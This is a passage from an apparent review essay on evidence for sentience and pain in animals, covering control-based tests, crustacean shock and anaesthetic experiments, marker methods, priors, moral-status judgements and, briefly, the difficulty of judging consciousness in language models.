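- unaware humans, such as people who are asleep, anaesthetised or looking at something they say they cannot see

A response that these subjects show is poor evidence of sentience. If researchers relied on such responses, a sceptic could accept all their observations of a fish and still maintain that it is "no more sentient than a potato". This test rules out much of what people ordinarily take as a sign of feeling.

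| Response ruled out | Examples from the controls |
|---|---|
| Approach and withdrawal | *Paramecium* jerks backwards from an electric shock |
| Reactions that look emotional | Decerebrate rats cry out and lick the injury |
| Reactions that change with hunger or painkillers | Decerebrate rats respond more to sugar when hungry, and morphine slows the tail reflex of spinal rats |
| Telling things apart | A climbing vine coils more readily around other plants than around itself, and some people can locate a touch that they cannot feel |
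| Learning that one event predicts another | Decerebrate cats learn which of two tones comes before a shock, and relearn it when researchers swap the tones |
| Learning this across a gap in time | Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people learn even when the signal ends before the event begins |
| Improving a built-in movement | Spinal rats learn to keep a leg raised, and decerebrate pigeons learn to direct their pecking at a key |

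Learning across a gap in time is the most surprising item. Psychologists long believed that people could do this only if they consciously understood the connection, and some researchers have used such learning as a marker of consciousness in animals.

Much of the evidence for fish pain fails the test. Fish exposed to harmful stimuli may rock or beat their tails, and painkillers reduce some of their reactions. Fish also learn to leave a place where they received a shock. Mason and Lavery argue that all of this could be nociception without pain. They also argue that a long list of such responses is not convincing when each one is weak evidence. The likelihood ratio supports this, because multiplying several ratios of 1 still gives 1.

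But the test is stricter than the likelihood ratio requires. If a single control shows a response and really feels nothing, this proves that the response can occur without feeling, but not how often it does. If 90% of sentient kinds could learn some task and only 10% of non-sentient kinds could, success would have a likelihood ratio of 9, even though some controls succeeded. A response found in one unusual control is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, while one found in plants, spinal cords and unaware people is close to worthless. Mason and Lavery are also most confident in ruling out responses that occur across the whole group of controls.

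A response that fails the test may still help answer a different question. Vets who already accept that cows can feel pain may use a cow's grimace to judge whether it is in pain now. But Sinmez and colleagues cite a review of 20 pain-assessment tools for farm animals that rated the evidence for 13 of them as low or very low in strength. They also warn that no such tool converts a score into an amount of felt pain.

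### Whether the test is circular

The test depends on the assumption that its controls feel nothing. A critic could reply that a decerebrate rat's behaviour is evidence that the rat feels, and that the test excludes this evidence in advance. Pflüger made a similar argument about the headless frog.

It would be circular to conclude that a decerebrate rat feels nothing only because its reactions are reflexes, and to call them reflexes only because a decerebrate rat can produce them. Mason and Lavery avoid this by giving a separate reason for each kind of control. Unaware people can say that they noticed nothing. Damage to the nerves outside the brain does not impair consciousness in people, which suggests that the spinal cord does not produce it. Mason and Lavery assume that plants and protozoa are not conscious because consciousness is commonly thought to need a nervous system, and that decerebrate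 mammals and birds are not conscious because they are thought to need the upper brain for it. Baluška and Reber reject the first view, and Merker rejects the second.

The test is therefore not circular, but its conclusions are only as secure as these assumptions. Using several kinds of control makes the conclusions more secure, because a single kind that responds without feeling anything is enough to show that the response does not require feeling. Suppose, for example, that each assumption has an 80% chance of being right and that the response occurs in three of the four kinds. If the assumptions were independent, the chance that at least one of those three kinds feels nothing would be 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. In practice the assumptions are not fully independent, because anyone who thinks that every cell is conscious will reject several of them at once.

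If Merker is right that some decerebrate animals feel, most of the list still holds, because withdrawal, the effect of painkillers and the improvement of a built-in movement also occur in spinal animals. But the case against cries and attacks as indicators would be much weaker, since it rests mostly on decerebrate animals.

Mason and Lavery cite experiments in which people learned to associate hidden pictures with a shock, but Mertens and Engelhard found no convincing evidence that people can learn to associate something with a threat without awareness. The argument that this kind of learning does not require feeling therefore depends mainly on controls other than unaware people, such as the decerebrate cats.

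Unaware people may also be misleading controls because they belong to a conscious species. A typist can find the keys without thinking about them only after years of deliberate practice. Similarly, some human abilities might work without awareness only because awareness helped to build them, and a species that had never been conscious might never acquire them. Mason and Lavery concede that this is possible. The objection doesn't apply to protozoa, which the test assumes have never been conscious.

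### What the controls have not convincingly done

Mason and Lavery consider what the controls cannot do as well as what they can. An ability is a more promising indicator of experience if all the controls lack it and people lose it whenever they lose awareness.

One candidate for better evidence is a response that uses information after a delay. People with blindsight can open their finger and thumb by the right amount to grasp an object they say they cannot see, but not if they have to wait two seconds before reaching. The same is true of reaching around an unseen obstacle. People with "numbsense", who have lost conscious touch, can likewise respond to a current touch but not to a recent one.

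Keeping a trace of an event is not enough. A Venus flytrap needs two touches to close, so something in the trap must preserve the effect of the first. The patients fail at a harder task, in which they must retain a detail such as an object's size and use it to guide a new movement. They may fail because the injury that removed conscious sight also damaged visual memory directly, rather than because such memory depends on conscious sight. Even if the indicator is sound, these tasks involve neutral sights and touches, so a fish that passed might consciously see the object and still be unable to suffer.

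Learning an arbitrary action for a reward is more relevant to suffering, because it depends on something good or bad happening to the learner. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival. If such learning requires the reward to feel good, these fish are sentient.

Nobody knows whether it does. The controls may have failed partly for lack of attempts, since it is hard to teach a new action to something that rarely moves without prompting. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform. Decerebrate duck embryos did learn to flex their feet to avoid shocks to their wings, but it is unclear whether that was a new action or only an adjusted reflex.

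The evidence from people is mixed too. In one experiment, volunteers controlled the temperature applied to one hand and believed their task was to keep it steady. The researchers were secretly using temperature changes to train them to do something else, such as tolerate more heat. The volunteers learned this whether or not they could report the changes. In another experiment, former opioid users pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. But they already knew what the lever was for, so the experiment does not show that an unfelt reward can teach a new action.

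Mason and Lavery propose a direct test in which volunteers would be given a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One control would bring a reward and another a punishment, both too faint to notice, and the third would do nothing. If people came to prefer the rewarded control, the goldfish's lever-pressing would be much weaker evidence, whereas if they never did, it would be somewhat stronger evidence.

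Animals might also be able to report their internal states. Researchers can reward a rat for pressing one lever after receiving a drug and another lever otherwise. Rats trained with a drug that causes anxiety also pressed the drug lever when researchers exposed them to a cat. Anti-anxiety medicine stopped them from recognising the drug. Rats that had learned to signal an alcohol hangover pressed the same lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour time shift that mimicked jet lag. These states have different physical causes but feel somewhat alike to people.

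A rat might detect a change in its body and choose the correct lever without experiencing anything, much as people with blindsight guess correctly about things they cannot see. Even decerebrate pigeons can use a light to tell when pecking will bring food. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest requiring over 90% accuracy, since unaware subjects seem to manage 60% or 70% at best. They would also penalise wrong answers and let the animal decline to choose, to discourage guessing. These changes would make the task a better measure of confidence, but an unconscious process could in principle be accurate too. Giving people the same task and asking what they felt would show whether anyone can pass it without awareness.

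Cleaner wrasse present a similar problem. They seem to recognise themselves in mirrors, which Mason and Lavery regard as strong evidence that the fish see and sense their own movements, but not that they can feel pain. To test for pain, Mason and Lavery would repeatedly expose a fish to two marks on its head, one painful and one harmless, that it could see only in the mirror. They would then put a painless copy of each mark on its tail, where the fish could see them directly, and check whether it reacted more to the copy of the painful mark.

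### Hermit crabs that weigh shocks against a shell

Crabs, prawns and their relatives have nervous systems very different from ours, so arguments about their feelings depend heavily on behaviour. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments on whether a crustacean will give up something valuable to escape an electric shock.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, which protect them from predators, and they rarely leave one unless another is available. In one experiment, researchers gave crabs a series of shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage each time. Most of the crabs eventually came out. Those in a preferred type of shell stayed until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, compared with 15.0 volts for those in a less attractive type.

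Another experiment varied the danger outside. Only 41% of the crabs came out when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it had a harmless smell and 95% when the researchers added no smell.

The shocks also changed what crabs did later. Researchers offered a new shell to crabs that had stayed in theirs through ten weak shocks. These crabs approached the new shell sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Another study found similar changes a day after the shocks.

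Elwood argues that a reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of the water, so the crabs must be making a decision. He considers the results consistent with pain but not proof of it.

He infers too quickly that a response is a decision because it is not a simple reflex. One reflex can inhibit another. The same problem arises with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which will cross a harmful substance to reach food if hungry enough. In a 2021 review of crustacean and octopus sentience, Jonathan Birch and colleagues were not convinced that this was a real trade-off, because hunger may simply suppress the worm's avoidance reflex. Similarly, the shock might drive a hermit crab out of its shell while the smell of a predator made it cling on. Fewer crabs would then leave, even if none of them had compared the two dangers.

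In the smell experiment, the crabs that left their shells did so at similar voltages whatever the water smelled of, which may even fit this explanation better. Perhaps the smell stopped some crabs from leaving at all, instead of making every crab tolerate a somewhat stronger shock. In the experiment with two types of shell, the average voltage at which crabs left differed between the two, which looks more like weighing the shock against the shell.

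The change a day later is harder to explain as one reflex blocking another, since neither the shock nor any other immediate threat was present, and the change affected a different activity, the search for a new shell. Rethink Priorities considers lasting protective behaviour more informative than immediate withdrawal, partly because conscious pain in people tends to leave a memory and change what they do afterwards. The evidence is still limited, because spinal rats also retain what they learn about a shock.

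Shore crabs can learn from shocks too, though not in every set-up. When they could choose between two dark shelters and were shocked in one, they tended to return to it at first but later became more likely to choose the other. In another experiment, a barrier let them reach only one shelter at a time, and they became reluctant to enter either. By Mason and Lavery's test, learning to avoid a place is weak evidence of pain.

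According to Sinmez and colleagues, the philosophers Brown and Birch argue that a trade-off's value as evidence depends on what kind of trade-off it is and on the nerve mechanism behind it. An animal might convert all its needs into a common currency, which the physiologist Michel Cabanac identified with pleasure. Experimenters could look for signs of such a currency in the animal's choices. If a crab has one and accepts the same extra shock for a better shell as for a certain amount of food, it should value the shell and the food about equally when it has to choose between them. There is no obvious reason why separate reflexes would produce such consistent choices. But the choices would show only that the crab assigns values to things, because a value can guide a choice without being felt.

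### Prawns, octopuses and pain relief

Another way to look for pain is to test whether an anaesthetic stops an animal from tending an injury. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, did this with 72 glass prawns. They brushed one of each prawn's eyestalks with seawater or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, and watched the animal for five minutes. They then brushed the same eyestalk with seawater or caustic soda and watched for another five minutes.

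Caustic soda made 28 of 36 prawns flick their tails, which is how they escape from danger, but seawater made none do so. The prawns then picked at the treated eyestalk with their claws and largely ignored the other one. Prawns given benzocaine beforehand groomed that eyestalk less.

The anaesthetic, benzocaine, had a small effect and did not reduce tail-flicking at all. It also seemed to irritate the prawns, since 32 of 36 flicked their tails when it touched them. Barr and Elwood accept that it may not have numbed the eyestalk properly. They had earlier reported similar results for prawns' antennae, but when other researchers tried to repeat that work in three other species, caustic soda, acid and anaesthetic had no effect on grooming or tail-flicking. The new experiment addresses some of the criticism, but it was done in the same laboratory, in 2006 and 2007.

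Even a perfect replication would be weak evidence of pain. A headless frog wipes acid from the spot where it was applied, so attention to an injury does not require a brain. A local anaesthetic stops signals before they leave the injured area, so it would reduce the grooming whether or not the signals led to a feeling. The hermit crabs' behaviour is better evidence because it changed with things unrelated to the injury.

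Seeking out pain relief would be better evidence of pain than a reflex. Sinmez and colleagues describe an experiment in which octopuses with acid injected into an arm came to prefer a chamber where they had received lidocaine, while octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not. The obvious explanation is that the octopuses valued the relief, although the experiment could not establish that the drug itself caused the preference, because no group received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine.

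The results were less clear for calves whose horn buds vets had removed under local anaesthetic. The calves preferred a pen where they had also received one longer-lasting painkiller, but avoided a pen where they had received another. The researchers suggested that the second drug had worn off while the calves were still in the pen, but did not test this. Mason and Lavery would discount even a clear result of this kind, because an animal can learn to associate a place with an event without feeling anything about it.

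### Choosing markers without a theory

The disagreements over crabs and octopuses reflect a wider problem, which Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, calls the measurement problem. Researchers need reliable signs of consciousness to develop a theory of it, but they need a theory to know which signs are reliable.

One approach is to adopt a theory of consciousness first and apply it to animals. Mikhalevich points out that this can decide which animals are conscious before anyone has examined them. A theory that requires language excludes every species except humans, and one that counts any suitable integration of information as conscious may include a great many. Another approach is to gather markers without relying on a theory, but then there is little reason to think that the markers indicate consciousness rather than some other ability.

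Birch prefers a middle course, which assumes only that consciousness helps with certain mental tasks. Researchers would look for abilities that awareness improves in people, as in some of the tests proposed for plants. Mason and Lavery adopt this approach. Its advantage is that researchers can check each of these markers in people. It would fail if consciousness were a by-product with no effect on behaviour, and it could miss animals in which consciousness helps with different tasks.

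In *All animals are conscious*, Andrews (2024) argues that the marker method cannot determine which animals are conscious. Her main example is the roundworm, which has several of the proposed markers although many researchers presume that it feels nothing. These researchers can accept that the worm is conscious, reject the markers it has, or reject the method. Andrews rejects the method and thinks only a secure theory of consciousness could answer the question.

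Mason and Lavery would reject the failed markers instead, which I think is better for now. A marker is much weaker evidence if it appears in many subjects that show no other sign of feeling, but that is no reason to abandon markers that have not failed. Andrews is right, though, that discarding bad markers does not prove that the remaining ones are good.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more hopeful. Mikhalevich reports that Seth compares the problem to the early study of temperature, when scientists had to improve their thermometers and their idea of temperature together. Consciousness may be harder to study, because researchers can check a marker directly only in humans, who can describe what they experience.

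### What to assume before the evidence is in

Andrews also proposes that scientists start by assuming that all animals are conscious and ask how they are conscious, because she expects this to lead to better research. Scientists have usually treated animals as unconscious until evidence shows otherwise. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, by Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), supports a similar change for many animals. They argue that methods built around verbal report underestimate consciousness in species that cannot speak.

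In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo (2026) also considers wider assumptions, such as that all living things or all beings with nervous systems are conscious. He argues that no single assumption suits every purpose. A scientist may adopt a working hypothesis because it leads to new experiments, even if the evidence favours a different one. Andrews's proposal is much more plausible as a working hypothesis than as a description of what we know. But a researcher who assumes that all animals are conscious cannot use a sponge as a negative control.

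Sebo prefers to describe what we know with probabilities rather than a simple yes or no. He suggests starting at 25%, 50% or 75%, or with a range from 10% to 90%, for beings that seem relevantly similar to confirmed cases, and lower for less similar beings.

The starting point matters so much because most bodily responses are weak evidence. If an observer starts with Sebo's range of 10% to 90%, seeing an animal withdraw from harm hardly changes it. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 12 would raise it to between 57% and 99%. A sceptic who started at 1% would reach only about 11% after seeing the same indicator, so people who agree about an experiment can still reach different conclusions about the animal.

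A prior of 50% expresses uncertainty, not a finding. Sebo also warns that the marker method may be lopsided, because researchers may raise their confidence when they find a marker more than they lower it when they do not. Researchers can guard against this simply by considering the likelihoods of both the marker's presence and its absence.

How we should treat an animal also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In one of Sebo's examples, ants have a 10% chance of being conscious and, if they are, can suffer a tenth as much as people. Someone who multiplies these figures would treat an ant's worst apparent pain as about 1% as bad as the worst human pain.

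### How people infer consciousness from descriptions

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues studied how 652 adults judged imaginary aliens. Because the aliens were imaginary, nobody had opinions about the species beforehand.

Participants read about pairs of alien species that differed in one respect, such as whether they could recognise themselves in a mirror. They rated how conscious each species was, with no definition of "conscious" provided. They then imagined a fire that had trapped a group of each species and chose which group to save.

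The group with the feature always had ten aliens. If a participant saved that group, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group, and if not, one fewer. The size of the other group eventually settled around the point where people valued the two groups equally. The table gives the averages from the second experiment, which had 212 participants.

| Feature | Aliens without the feature that people valued as much as ten with it |
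|---|---|
| Can tell apart very similar shades of red | 16.2 |
| Can learn that a treat follows a light after a one-second gap | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has the same DNA building blocks as humans | 12.2 |
| Has a left and a right eye, not an upper and a lower one | 11.1 |
| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hides after stealing food | 9.7 |

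The two abilities with the greatest effect are both on Mason and Lavery's list of poor indicators. Participants also rated aliens with red blood as more conscious, although blood colour has no known connection with experience.

In the first experiment, 50 people rated aliens, some of which would endure uncomfortable cold to get sweeter berries and looked away from angry faces when in a bad mood. These features are more direct evidence of good and bad feelings than sharp colour vision is, but their effect on the ratings was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Self-recognition and hiding together raised the ratings by about 17 points out of 100, more than any other feature.

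People generally chose to save the aliens they considered more conscious, but Mazor and colleagues could not show that beliefs about consciousness explained the preference for human-like biology. The participants were English speakers recruited online, and gave nearly all the aliens high ratings. A written description is also much less vivid than a folding leaf or a crying face. Even so, the experiments show that features that are poor evidence of experience influence people's judgements.

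*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI systems are harder to judge than any of the living cases. Researchers can check behavioural indicators in people against what people say they feel, and can extend them to animals partly because animals share our biology. They have no confirmed case of a conscious AI system to check the indicators against. Language models also learn to reproduce human conversation, so they may describe feelings because they are imitating people, whereas nobody supposes that an injured animal learned to limp by copying others in pain. For this reason, Cabral-Calderin and colleagues warn that relying on verbal reports may lead researchers to overestimate consciousness in language models. When Chandaria and colleagues calculated the probability that current language models can be conscious, they got results from below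 1% to about 80%, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate.
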